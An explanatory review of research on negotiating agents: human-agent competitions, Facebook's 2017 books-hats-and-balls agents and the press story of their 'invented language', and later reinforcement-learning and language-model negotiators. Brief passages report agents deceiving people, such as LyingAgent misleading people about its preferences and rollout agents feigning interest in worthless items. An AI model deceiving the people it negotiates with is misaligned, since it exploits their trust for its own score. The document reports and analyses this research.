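Other experiments used Colored Trails, a game in which players cross a board of coloured squares and give up a chip of the same colour for each square they enter. They can trade chips to get the ones they need. In one version, two players first decide whether to reveal what they need and then have two rounds of bargaining. Revealing it makes a good trade easier to find, but it also makes the player easier for the other side to exploit.

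Kraus and colleagues hoped that equilibrium agents would do well with people, because earlier studies had found that people often follow equilibrium strategies when deciding whether to reveal private information. But the scores depended more on the bargaining than on the decision to reveal. In the first round, the equilibrium agents made very generous offers, which people usually accepted, leaving the agents with little. In the last round, they made very selfish offers, and people rejected most of them. The equilibrium agents did worse than people, while SIGAL, an agent that had learned from data how people respond to offers, did better than both. It revealed its information gradually and made offers that were good for people without giving up its own gains.

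SIGAL could adjust to small rule changes without new data, but a completely new game would need a new set of human negotiations and much work on the model. The same is true of most agents that learn from people. For instance, Ficici and Pfeffer trained agents on human play in Colored Trails. Their agents performed about as well as people and left the other players with high scores, but only in that game.

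Katz and Kraus found a way for an agent to learn from less data. Their agent played the ultimatum game against a series of people and drew conclusions about offers it had never made. If somebody accepted £30 out of £100, the agent also recorded every larger offer as a success, and if somebody rejected £20, it recorded every smaller offer as a failure. It then offered the next person less after an acceptance and more after a rejection. On average, the agent earned more than people did. The method suits bargaining over a single sum of money, where a larger offer is always better for the other side, but it would be harder to apply to negotiations over several issues.

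An equilibrium strategy can work well against people. In a three-player Colored Trails game, an equilibrium agent did significantly better than people in one role. In another role, the researchers had to make the agent more cautious about risk and allow for opponents who don't always choose their best move. The successful agents in Lin and Kraus's survey shared no single feature, but several learned from past negotiations, and several used some randomness, which makes an agent harder to manipulate.

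The researchers in these studies assigned the utility functions used for scoring, so people bargained for points rather than for a salary or fishing rights of their own. An agent that adds up points without error has an advantage in such a test, and its better scores don't show that it could judge what a real employer or government wants.

### Virtual humans

Some researchers wanted agents that people could practise negotiating with. Traum and colleagues built on-screen characters that negotiate in conversation. In one exercise, the trainee has to persuade a virtual doctor to move a clinic out of a war zone. Besides a good bidding strategy, the character needs speech recognition, a model of its own emotions, and a way to reason about what the trainee knows and wants.

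The doctor switches between negotiating strategies during the conversation. It chooses a strategy based on how good the likely outcome is for it, how good the outcome could be, how much control it has over the talks and how much it trusts the trainee. If the talks seem likely to leave it worse off, it may become aggressive. In other situations, it looks for an issue that the two sides can usefully discuss.

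Traum and colleagues tested their prototypes on cadets and civilians and reported that people enjoyed the exercises and could learn from their mistakes. They did not measure how well the characters negotiated. The doctor character could not consider arbitrary offers, so a trainee's sensible but unexpected proposal would fail.

### IAGO and the first human-agent league

IAGO (Interactive Arbitration Guide Online), a platform by Mell and Gratch, made it easier to test agents on people. It runs in a web browser, so researchers can recruit people online. ANAC used it for a human-agent league that began in 2017.

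The two sides in IAGO divide up sets of items. Either side can make a partial offer, which covers some of the items and leaves the rest for later. People can also state a preference, choose from a list of prepared messages and send an emoji to show how they feel. The agent receives all of this in a form it can process, so its designer doesn't have to write software that understands English. The agent can reply with any text.

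*Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League of the Automated Negotiating Agents* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) describes a ten-minute negotiation over four kinds of item, in quantities of three, two, six and three. Both sides cared most about the set of six, but they valued the two sets of three differently, so there was room for a trade.

Each agent negotiated with about 25 people in the United States, and nobody met more than one agent. People who got better results had a higher chance of winning a small prize. Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how satisfied they were with the deal, how much they liked the agent and whether they would negotiate with it again. The organisers combined these ratings into a likeability score and awarded separate prizes for points and likeability.

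The five entrants competed alongside Pinocchio, a simple agent that came with the platform. Pinocchio asked about the person's preferences, made fair partial offers and showed only positive emotions. Two agents scored significantly more points than Pinocchio. LyingAgent, which misled people about what it wanted, scored 9.64 more, and Agent Cena scored 6.86 more. Cena opened by demanding 90% of the total value, conceded slowly until the last three minutes and sent angry, aggressive messages.

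Mell and colleagues note that earlier research showed that displaying negative emotions can win concessions, both in negotiations between people and in those between people and agents. Cena's result is consistent with this, but it doesn't show how much the anger contributed, because Cena also made higher demands than Pinocchio and nobody tested a polite version of Cena.

People liked Pinocchio more than any of the entrants. Agent Wotan's rating was the closest, 1.18 points lower, and Elphaba's was 1.47 lower. Wotan's bidding strategy was similar to Cena's, but Wotan conceded further and faster. The more messages Wotan sent, the more people liked it, while Cena's messages had the opposite effect. People also liked each of these two agents less when it took a larger share of the negotiation points. LyingAgent showed no such pattern, probably because many people did not realise how well it had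 done.

Most of the agents made poor use of what people told them. People make few offers, so their statements about what they want should be valuable, and they seldom lied about their preferences. But for most agents, the number of such statements had no significant link to the agent's score, and Elphaba scored lower when people told it more. Each agent faced only about 25 people, and many comparisons were possible, so some of these patterns may be due to chance.

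### Favours and repeated negotiations

An agent loses nothing by being disliked if it never meets the same person again. In 2018, the organisers therefore had each person negotiate with the same agent three times, for seven minutes each time. They gave prizes only for points because they expected an agent that annoyed people early on to lose points later. Mell, Gratch and colleagues (2019) report the results for the entrants and Pinocchio in *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff*.

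Equalist, from Bar-Ilan University, won with an average total of 89.72 points. Pinocchio scored 72.82, and the average for all the agents was 76.96. Equalist traded favours between negotiations. It offered the person a very good deal in the first and asked for one in return in the second. In the third, when it had no future favours to protect, it bargained hard.

Equalist seems to have lost few points by doing the favour. It averaged 24.5 points in the first negotiation, when the average for all the agents was 24.8. In the second, it averaged 36.1 against 26.7 overall, and in the third it was still about 3 points above average. Mell and colleagues suggest that people understand that they owe a favour but have trouble keeping track of its size. Equalist did not succeed with everybody. The competition also did not test its strategy without the favours, so part of its lead may have come from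 other features.

Across all the agents, people gave lower ratings to those that finished further ahead of them, and higher ratings when the two sides had found deals with a high total value. Winning by a large margin hurt an agent's rating mainly when the total was high, and people did not seem to mind losing when it was low.

Mell and colleagues offer two explanations. People who miss the good trades may not notice they are losing, or they may object more when the agent takes most of the extra value the two sides created together. Either way, an agent designed to be popular and win has an incentive to leave joint gains undiscovered. Equalist largely did this, settling for lopsided deals that favoured one side and then the other. Two sides that took turns this way would get less in total than if they looked for good trades every time.

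These patterns don't show what causes what. People may dislike an agent because it is beating them, or bargain differently because they already dislike it. Pleasantness alone also had limited value as a strategy. Glinda, a friendly agent that conceded readily, was the most popular, rated 17.7 out of 21, but Equalist earned the most points.

The league continued on IAGO until 2022. *Pilot* (2020) describes the agent that won the 2020 challenge and lists teaching, mediation and conversational assistants such as Siri and Alexa as possible uses for such agents.

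### The 2025 pilot

ANAC returned to human opponents in August 2025 with a pilot in Montreal at IJCAI, a large AI conference. This time the people were the contestants, competing for a share of a prize. They exchanged offers with agents for up to five minutes, without any text. Aydoğan and colleagues report 1,456 negotiations, while ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025) reports 1,452 by 27 people. The table shows figures for the three scenario types, with scores out of 100.

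| Scenario | Negotiations | Average score | Ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade between businesses | 446 | 36.45 | 49% |
| Dividing survival tools on an island | 477 | 30.93 | 47% |
| Dividing groceries | 529 | 29.75 | 40% |

More than half of the negotiations failed, but the scoring rules encouraged people to take risks. Anyone who negotiated more than four times in a scenario kept only their three best results, so contestants could refuse any offer that was not excellent and start again. The two winners negotiated 177 and 203 times and averaged more than 95 points on the results that counted.

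Aydoğan and colleagues conclude from the pilot that agents need to explain themselves better and suit people better. They may be right, but the failure rate is weak evidence for it, because a contestant holding out for a near-perfect deal would probably have refused a well-explained offer too. The contestants were also an unusual group. They were attending an AI conference, five of them conducted more than half of the negotiations, and one of the winners had designed an agent that shared first place in that year's supply chain league.

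### Free text and language models

In the new league's first full season, in 2026, the agent and the person still take turns making offers, but both can now attach any text they like. Designers can write their agent's code, combine ready-made bidding and acceptance strategies, or edit a language model's instructions. An agent built on a language model can read ordinary English. NegoChat needed a special module to do this, and IAGO avoided the need by giving people prepared messages.

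In the competition described in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026* (Baarslag, 2026), agents first negotiate with language models that imitate people with different personalities. The best agents then negotiate with people recruited online, who also fill in questionnaires about them. Screening agents with language models saves money, but it brings back the problem that Lin and Kraus described. An agent may do well in the first stage because it suits the habits of language models, and a design that works better with people could be eliminated before it faces any.

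The league also replaced IAGO with an interface that shows people how their utility has changed during the negotiation and how the possible outcomes compare. According to ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026), these displays are meant to encourage rational behaviour. They make the contest fairer because people no longer have to calculate utilities in their heads. But they also make people behave more like programs, so an agent's results may not carry over to people who bargain without the displays.

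The season ended in August, when ANAC announced winners for individual advantage and for people's subjective evaluations. ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) also shows a leaderboard from the automated runs before the final. An agent called Closerv22 came first with 5,948 of a possible 10,000 points, and ANAC's default agent came last with 2,500.

The ranking of the other agents is unreliable. Each negotiated only 24 times per run, and scores varied so much that an average could easily be off by 850 points, when only 934 points separated first place from tenth. In ANAC's *Tournament 19180 Results*, which lists several of these runs, hagent came first in one run and nineteenth two runs later. NeoNegotiator rose from twenty-first to third between the same two runs. Neither agent's version number had changed.

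ANAC plans a human-agent team league for 2027, called Hybrid Intelligence, which will score the agent and the person on what they achieve together. The agent will need to work well with its partner as well as get a good deal from the other side.

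## How did neural networks learn to bargain in English?

Before 2017, programs that negotiated in typed English usually translated each message into a formal language before choosing a reply, as NegoChat did. Building such a system for a new subject takes a lot of work, because someone has to label the meaning of messages in a set of example conversations.

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained a single neural network to read messages, decide what to do and write replies. It learned from unlabelled records of people bargaining. The researchers, from Facebook's AI laboratory and the Georgia Institute of Technology, believed it was the first negotiator to learn all these skills from data.

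### Books, hats and balls

Two players see the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, and have to divide them. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole collection is worth 10 to each player. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so the players can't both score 10.

The players exchange typed messages until one of them indicates that they have reached a deal. Each then separately enters the division they think they agreed on, and both score 0 if the entries conflict. After ten turns, they can end the negotiation without a deal, and both then score 0.

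In one dialogue that Lewis and colleagues reproduce, two players divide three books, two hats and a ball. The first player values each book at 1, each hat at 3 and the ball at 1. The second values each book at 2, each hat at 1 and the ball at 2. The first player asks for the books and the hats, the second asks for a book as well as the ball, and the first agrees. The first player scores 8 and the second scores 4.

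This deal is Pareto-efficient, but another would have given the players more in total. Each book that passes from the first player to the second lowers the first player's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 2. If the first player kept only the hats, the scores would be 6 and 8, and that deal is also the Nash point.

There are only 24 ways to divide these items, so two programs exchanging formal offers could go through all of them almost instantly. The game is hard for a neural network because it has to work out from a few short English messages what the other side wants and what the two sides have agreed.

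The researchers recruited pairs of people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected 5,808 dialogues. They paid each worker 15 cents per dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns and 7.6 words per turn. People reached a deal in 80.1% of them, and 76.9% of the deals were Pareto-efficient. The dialogues covered 2,236 combinations of items and values, and the researchers set aside 252 of these for testing.

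### Imitating both speakers

The first version of the agent was a recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. It starts with six numbers, which give the quantity of each type of item and its value to the agent. At each point in the dialogue, it estimates the probability of each possible next word. When the dialogue ends, another part of the network predicts who gets which items.

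Each human dialogue provided two training examples, one from each player's point of view, with markers to distinguish the messages that player wrote from those the player read. The training adjusted the network to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicted what people did:

loss = − Σ log p(word | earlier words, own values) − 0.5 · Σ log p(allocation of items | dialogue, own values)

The first sum runs over the words of the dialogue, and the second over the parts of the final division. A word that a person wrote adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the network gave it a probability of 0.05.

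The network learned to predict both players' words, so it could write its own side's messages and also simulate the other side's replies.

The model trained to imitate human negotiators wrote fluent English but bargained badly. Lewis's slides, *Deal of No Deal?*, show it agreeing when the other side asks for everything. People accept offers in a few common phrases but word counteroffers in many different ways, so the model tends to give any particular counteroffer a lower probability than a simple acceptance.

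The method for choosing words probably made the problem worse. To make the agent less erratic, the researchers had it favour likely words more strongly than people do, by in effect squaring each word's probability and then rescaling the results to sum to 1. If people in some situation begin their reply with "deal" 40% of the time, and with each of six other words 10% of the time, the agent would begin with "deal" 73% of the time.

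### Practising for points

The researchers next used reinforcement learning to train the agent to seek a high score. They had two copies of the imitator negotiate with each other in 4,086 simulated dialogues. They updated one copy, the learner, based on the results and kept the other fixed.

After each dialogue, every word that the learner had written got a share of the credit or blame:

R(word t) = γ^(T − t) · (r − μ)

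Here r is the learner's score in the dialogue, μ is the running average of its scores, T is the length of the dialogue, and t is the word's position in it. With γ set at 0.95, later words get more credit. Training then makes words with a positive R more likely in similar situations and words with a negative R less likely.

Suppose the learner has been averaging 6 points and gets a deal worth 9. The last word of the dialogue receives 3, and a word 20 places earlier receives 3 × 0.95²⁰, or about 1.1. If the dialogue ends without a deal, the last word receives −6. So the learner could be penalized heavily for being too stubborn, but only if its practice partner was willing to walk away.

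After every four of these updates, the researchers made one update on the human dialogues to keep the learner's English close to human English.

### Planning with rollouts

The third method leaves the training alone and changes how the agent chooses its messages. Before it replies, the agent drafts 10 candidate messages. For each one, it simulates five ways the rest of the dialogue might go, writing both sides' words itself. These simulations are called rollouts. The agent then calculates the value of each candidate message u:

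value of u = average over the simulated endings of r(o) · p(o | dialogue)

Here o is the division of the items the network predicts at the end, r(o) is what o is worth to the agent, and p is the probability the network assigns to o. Multiplying by p accounts for the risk that the two sides enter different divisions and score 0. The agent sends the message with the highest value.

In an example from Lewis and colleagues, the other side offers the agent one book and wants everything else. The book is worth 1 point to the agent, and each of the three hats is worth 3. The agent can accept or demand all the hats. In their simplified picture, demanding the hats leads to scores of 9 and 6 in two simulated endings, an average of 7.5, while accepting always leads to 1.

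With five endings and made-up probabilities, the calculation for refusing might look like this:

| Simulated reply to the refusal | Agent gets | Score r | Probability p | r × p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 3 hats | 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Agrees | 3 hats | 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Offers two hats, and the agent accepts | 2 hats | 6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Offers two hats, and the agent accepts | 2 hats | 6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
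| Walks away | Nothing | 0 | – | 0 |

The average is 5.16, while accepting is worth only 0.95 if the network is 95% sure of the division after accepting, so the agent refuses. The plain imitator might well have accepted, because people often accept offers.

Game-playing programs had used similar planning before, but board games have a limited number of legal moves, while a negotiator can write almost anything. Drafting a short list of messages first makes the search manageable. Rollouts can also lead agents to choose messages that people seldom write, and the agents sometimes feigned interest in items of no value to them.

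### Results against the imitator and against people

The researchers tested the plain imitator and versions of it with reinforcement learning, rollouts, or both. Each negotiated with the imitator and with people on Mechanical Turk, using combinations of items and values that had not appeared in training. The researchers told the people that their partner was human, and few seemed to realise that it wasn't.

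In the table, the agent's score comes first and the opponent's second. The averages over all dialogues count a failure to agree as 0.

| Opponent | Agent | Average score, all dialogues | Average score, deals only | Dialogues ending in a deal | Deals that were Pareto-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Imitator | 5.4 to 5.5 | 6.2 to 6.2 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| Imitator | Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 7.9 to 4.7 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
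| Imitator | Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 7.9 to 5.5 | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| Imitator | Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 8.8 to 4.5 | 94.4% | 74.8% |
| People | Imitator | 4.7 to 5.8 | 6.2 to 7.6 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| People | Reinforcement learning | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| People | Rollouts | 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.1 to 7.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| People | Both | 4.6 to 4.2 | 8.0 to 7.1 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

Being tough did not hurt the agent against the imitator. The version with both methods scored 8.3 to the imitator's 4.2, and it reached a deal in 94.4% of dialogues, more often than two imitators did when bargaining with each other.

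When negotiating with people, the same agent reached a deal in only 57.2% of dialogues. It still outscored them on average, 4.6 to 4.2, whereas the plain imitator lost 4.7 to 5.8. But the agent's own average was no higher than the imitator's. Its toughness put it ahead only because the people's average fell by 1.6 points.

Rollouts alone would have been the best choice for a user who cared only about their own score, averaging 5.2 points with people. Reinforcement learning lowered the agent's average with people, with or without rollouts. Lewis and colleagues write that their agents trained by reinforcement learning outperform the imitator in negotiations with people. This is true of the average score in completed deals and the gap between the two sides' scores, but not of the agents' own average when failed negotiations are included. ANESIA's results had the same weakness.

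About 43% of the best agent's dialogues with people ended without an agreement. Facebook's announcement of the research was more flattering. It reported that this agent matched human negotiators, and that while people sometimes walk away, the model "negotiates until it achieves a successful outcome".

### Why people walked away

Lewis and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to aggressive tactics. The version with both methods took an average of 7.2 turns to settle with people, compared with 5.3 for the imitator. Agents that pursued a high score also tended to reword the same demand at every turn. The imitator often gave in, but people often preferred scoring nothing to accepting the demand.

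In a dialogue from Lewis's slides, the agent writes four times in a row that it will take the balls and the hat. The person asks whether the agent is reading their messages, repeats that they need two balls and the book, and ends the negotiation.

Because the simulated partner gives in too readily, the agent overestimates the value of holding out. Suppose a person has offered the agent a deal worth 6, and the agent could hold out for one worth 9. Holding out is the better choice only if the person gives in more than two-thirds of the time. If the simulated partner gives in 90% of the time, the agent values holding out at 8.1. If real people give in only half the time, holding out is worth 4.5, and the agent should have taken the 6. The agent that used both methods was exposed to this error during practice and again during planning.

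The agent also learned to open with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counteroffer, which annoyed people. The researchers attribute this to the human dialogues, where messages with these openings usually came at the end of the bargaining. A simulated partner that has learned this pattern is likely to accept whatever follows "I agree".

The test conditions may also have made people quicker to walk away. In the original data collection, a worker got the same pay for a deal worth 4 points as for no deal, because the bonus required a maximum score. If people in the tests were paid on the same terms, they lost no money by rejecting a poor deal. They also believed they were facing another person. They might have accepted worse offers from a program, as people do in the ultimatum game.

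Persistence sometimes helped both sides. In one dialogue, the agent valued a book at 6 points, a hat at 4 and each of three balls at 0, while the person valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The agent asked for the book and the hat. The person wanted the book and offered everything else, which would have given the agent 4 points and the person 3. The agent asked for the same items again, and the person accepted the three balls. The agent scored 10 and the person 6, so both did better than under the person's proposal.

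### Did Facebook shut down bots that had invented a language?

In the summer of 2017, press coverage made one detail of the training much better known than the results. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) reported that Facebook had abandoned an experiment after two programs appeared to be chatting in a language only they understood. Many other outlets ran similar stories, some presenting the episode as an emergency.

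In early experiments where both agents learned at once, the researchers had seen them drift away from English. *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduces a transcript that *The Atlantic* had published in June. An agent called Bob writes messages such as "i can i i everything else", followed by a string of full stops. Alice, the other agent, replies each time with a slight variation on the words in the post's title. A Facebook spokesperson told the magazine that such conversations sometimes still ended in a deal.

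The agents' English can degrade because their reward depends only on the score, and they gain nothing by writing well. When both agents are learning, a garbled phrase that happens to win a good deal becomes more common, and the other agent adapts to it. In an interview quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes, Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave the example of an agent that repeats "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item.

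The remedy was to freeze one of the agents. A fixed partner that has learned only from human dialogues is less likely to respond well to gibberish, so training favors a learner that keeps writing something like English. The extra updates on human dialogues also helped. The published method included both measures, and Facebook explained them in its June announcement, weeks before the story of a shutdown spread.

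Lewis told Snopes that there had been "no panic" and that the project was still running. The aim was to build bots that could talk to people, so when the bots' English broke down, the researchers stopped those experiments and changed the training. Batra also criticised the coverage in a post on 31 July, according to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017).

It is doubtful that the agents had invented a language. Lewis conceded that they had a simple one "in some sense". Language Log found it unclear whether the messages had anything like the word, phrase and sentence structure of a human language, and compared them to what Google Translate produces from nonsense. Alice's messages hardly change during the published exchange, so there is little evidence in it that the repeated words carried information about the deal.

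The agent's wording changed slightly despite the precautions. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, as a number of equally likely choices. On human dialogues from the test set, it rose from 5.47 for the imitator to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. Lewis and colleagues note that the increase may partly reflect a different strategy rather than worse English.

### The same game with larger models

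Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to the game with GPT-3.5, a much larger model from OpenAI that could already write good English. They had two copies of the model play 500 games, kept the dialogues with above-average scores, and trained the model further on them. They repeated this process up to ten times, so both sides changed from round to round.

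Before this training, GPT-3.5 often invented items or lost track of its own values, and it reached a valid deal with its copy in only 6.8% of games. After ten rounds, it did so in 96.4% of games, and its average score had risen from 0.4 to 5.8. With people, its average rose from 0.8 to 4.9, and it reached a deal in 76.5% of games. Human mistakes caused some of the remaining failures. These people had more reason to settle than the workers who supplied the 2017 dialogues, because they earned 20 cents for every point.

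Liao and colleagues found that the model had mostly learned to follow the rules and reach agreement, and saw no sign that it had learned negotiating tactics. They also tried a strictly competitive version, in which each side's reward was its own score minus the other's. In that version, the model got better at reaching deals with its copy but did not improve against GPT-4, so practising against itself had again taught it habits that did not carry over to other opponents.

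Reinforcement learning has since produced much stronger negotiators. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that earned more than twice the reward of larger models, including GPT-5.4. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), small models learned to reject poor offers, explain the problem and propose an alternative. When they bargained over goods from Craigslist, the share of their messages with phrases such as "final offer" rose from 3% to 23%, but the wording generally stayed polite.

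## Can strategy be trained without spoiling the language?

In Lewis and colleagues' agent, one network decided both what to ask for and how to word it, so training it for a high score also changed its English. A score can't show whether the demand or the wording decided the outcome. If a clear, polite message asks for too much and the talks fail, training makes the good wording less likely along with the demand.

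Regular updates on human dialogues limited the damage to the agent's language, but they also moved its strategy back towards what people do, including their readiness to accept offers. In 2018, two teams tried separating the choice of what to say from the wording.

### Fifty codes for what a message does

Yarats and Lewis (2018), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, built an agent that first picks one of 50 codes and then writes a message to match. Nobody defined the codes by hand. The agent learned them from the books, hats and balls dialogues in three steps:

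1. One network gives each human message a code. Using only the codes so far and the list of items, it has to predict the other side's next message and the deal the two would reach if they stopped there. During training, it tries all 50 codes on each message and keeps the one that works best.
2. A second network learns to write a message from a code and the dialogue so far. It doesn't see what the items are worth to the agent, so it has to rely on the code for what to ask for.
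3. A third network learns to choose the next code from the dialogue and the agent's values.

Reinforcement learning then changes only the third network, so it can alter which code the agent picks but not how the agent turns a code into English.

Because the codes depend on a message's effect, messages with different wording can share a code. When two books, a hat and two balls were to be divided, a request for the hat and one book had the same code as an offer to give up one book and both balls, because both propose the same division.

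The codes helped even before any reinforcement learning. Over 1,000 negotiations against a word-by-word imitator, the new agent averaged 6.75 points, compared with 5.33 for the imitator against its own copy. A version that learned its codes without the separate first step scored 4.68.

Codes also made rollouts more useful. An agent that drafts ten messages word by word may produce ten ways of asking for the hat, and it learns little from simulating them all. Yarats and Lewis had the agent choose several different codes and draft one message for each. Against the same model without rollouts, ordinary rollouts raised the agent's average score from 5.08 to 7.81, and rollouts with different codes raised it to 8.41.

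Reinforcement learning produced high scores but less human-like English when it changed the whole network. Restricting it to the choice of code still raised scores, and the language stayed close to people's. The restricted agent sent the same message twice in 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% for an agent trained with the 2017 method.

The researchers also ran 1,415 dialogues on Mechanical Turk, in which people rated their partner's language from 1 to 5.

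| Method | Score, with codes | Score, word by word | Language, with codes | Language, word by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.42 | 5.30 | 3.68 | 3.56 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 6.01 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| Rollouts | 7.45 | 6.99 | 3.55 | 3.43 |

People paired with other people scored 6.64 and got a language rating of 3.85. The agent with codes did better in every row, but its lead fell from 1.42 points in the imitation-only test against a model to 0.12 with people. Yarats and Lewis don't report how many of these dialogues ended in a deal, or whether the averages include failures, so we can't tell from the scores whether people still walked away.

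The new agent also wrote more original messages. About 60% of its distinct messages did not appear in the training data, compared with 18% for a similar model without codes. It contradicted itself slightly more often, for example by saying it needed the hat and then offering it, but only in about 1% of messages.

### Haggling over second-hand goods

In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) separated strategy from language by hand, using a parser, a manager and a generator. Suppose a buyer writes that $275 is a little high for an old television and asks, "How about 150?" The parser uses keywords and simple rules to reduce this to a coarse dialogue act, propose(price=150). The manager picks the next act, such as counter(price=245), based on the acts so far. The generator then searches the human dialogues for a sentence that made a counteroffer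 in a similar situation and fills in the new price.

The manager chooses among fewer than ten kinds of act, plus a rounded price. Rewarding it for good deals can't damage the grammar, because people wrote the sentences that the generator uses. But the acts leave out most of a message's meaning. If the buyer asks about scratches, the manager registers only a question and selects the act of giving information, so the generator has to use the question's wording to find a suitable answer.

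People have little to say about books, hats and balls, so the researchers also collected 6,682 dialogues about real items from Craigslist, a classified-ads site. The dataset, CraigslistBargain, uses 1,402 advertisements for housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics. Mechanical Turk workers played buyer and seller. Both saw the asking price, and the buyer also had a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of it. The dialogues averaged 9.2 turns of 15.5 words, about twice as many words per turn as in the 2017 game. People praised their goods, mentioned sick relatives and asked for extras. In one dialogue, the seller of the $275 television accepted $225 and agreed to deliver it.

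The researchers scored each side 1 for getting its target price and 0 for a price halfway between the two targets. The television buyer's target was $192 and the seller's was $275, so the halfway point was $233.50. At a price of $225, the buyer scored 0.2 and the seller −0.2.

They then had people bargain with nine versions of the system or with each other, and rate from 1 to 5 how much their partner had behaved like a reasonable human. The table shows some of the Craigslist results. The utilities seem to cover only completed deals.

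| Negotiator | Human-likeness | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.3 | 91% | −0.07 |
| Word model, imitation | 3.0 | 75% | −0.32 |
| Act model, imitation | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 |
| Act model with hand-written rules | 3.6 | 75% | 0.23 |
| Word model, trained for its own utility | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 |
| Act model, trained for its own utility | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 |

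Reinforcement learning ruined the word models' English. The researchers trained one model for its own utility, one for fair deals and one for long conversations. Each model's three most common sentences made up 81.6% of its output in the first case and 100% in the other two. The model trained for long conversations, playing a buyer, kept telling the seller that the item was "in good condition condition". This training left out the updates on human dialogues that had protected the 2017 agent's language, so the results show how the reward affects language without them.

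Separating strategy from language preserved the act models' English but did not improve the strategy. The act model trained for its own utility learned to name a price and stick to it. It got its target price when people gave in, but only 22% of its negotiations ended in a deal, a lower share than for the word model whose English had broken down.

He et al. blame the practice partner, which, like the one used in 2017, imitated human negotiators and gave in too easily. Training the agent to choose dialogue acts instead of words doesn't fix this problem.

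The agent worked better when a hand-written rule set its prices. The learned model chose the kind of act, and the rule set any counteroffer halfway between the two sides' current prices. This agent reached a deal 75% of the time, and people found it the most human-like of all the systems. Whether it also outscored the stubborn model depends on how failed negotiations are scored. If a failure counts as 0, the stubborn model scores slightly higher, at 0.22 to 0.17. With the penalty of −1 that the researchers used in training, it scores much lower, at −0.56 to −0.08. In the game with books, hats and balls, a similar rule-based agent averaged 5.2 points, compared with 3.3 for the stubborn model.

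### Practice partners that don't give in

If the practice partner causes the stubbornness, a better partner should reduce it. A partner trained by imitation has seldom seen anyone repeat an unfair demand five times, so it has no good reply. Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, therefore updated the partner during training. The partner selects the 500 negotiations in which the learner made the moves the partner rated least likely. An expert finishes these negotiations in the partner's place, and the partner then trains on the expert's replies. This makes it more likely to refuse when the learner keeps repeating an unfair demand.

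The expert was a model trained on all the human dialogues, while the learner and its partner started with a less varied selection of them. In tests with 101 people, the agent scored higher than one trained on a mixture of rewards and human dialogues, and it reached more Pareto-efficient deals than one trained on rewards alone. Even the expert scored lower than the people it faced. When the starting dialogues were more varied, picking negotiations at random worked better than picking the surprising ones. The agents exchanged only dialogue acts, so the study couldn't test whether their English would have suffered.

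Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, revisited the 2017 word-by-word agent and its game. They pointed out that most of the human dialogues end in a deal, so an imitator rarely learns to walk away. As one remedy, they trained a stubborn agent in the usual way, then used it as the practice partner for a new agent. If a dialogue reached 20 messages, both sides scored 0, so the new agent had to learn to compromise.

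The other remedy was a fairer reward, which subtracts three-quarters of the gap between the two sides' scores from the agent's own score. A split of 10 points to 6 is then worth 10 − 0.75 × 4 = 7 to the agent, less than the 8 it gets when each side scores 8. The researchers trained six agents, one for each pairing of two rewards with three practice partners, and tested each agent in about 100 conversations with people.

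| Reward | Practice partner | Agent's score | Person's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Imitator | 5.58 | 4.70 | 20% |
| Own score | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24% |
| Own score | Stubborn agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 10% |
| Fair | Imitator | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6% |
| Fair | Stubborn agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5% |

The self-interested agent failed half as often after practising against a stubborn partner. A fair partner didn't help, probably because it was easy to exploit. Chawla and colleagues consider the self-interested agent trained with the stubborn partner the best of the six, and it had the highest combined score. But most of the improvement was in the people's scores, and the differences between the agents' own scores were not statistically significant. The agents with the fair reward failed less often, and people liked them more. The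 researchers also tried training an agent against a variety of partners, but training became unstable when the partner kept changing.

### Language models

Large language models can write good English before they learn to negotiate, which removes much of the original difficulty. In recent systems, the model also states its formal offer separately from its message, so a program can read the offer without interpreting the text. But the same network writes both, so training it with rewards can still change the wording. Some researchers therefore add a penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those it started with.

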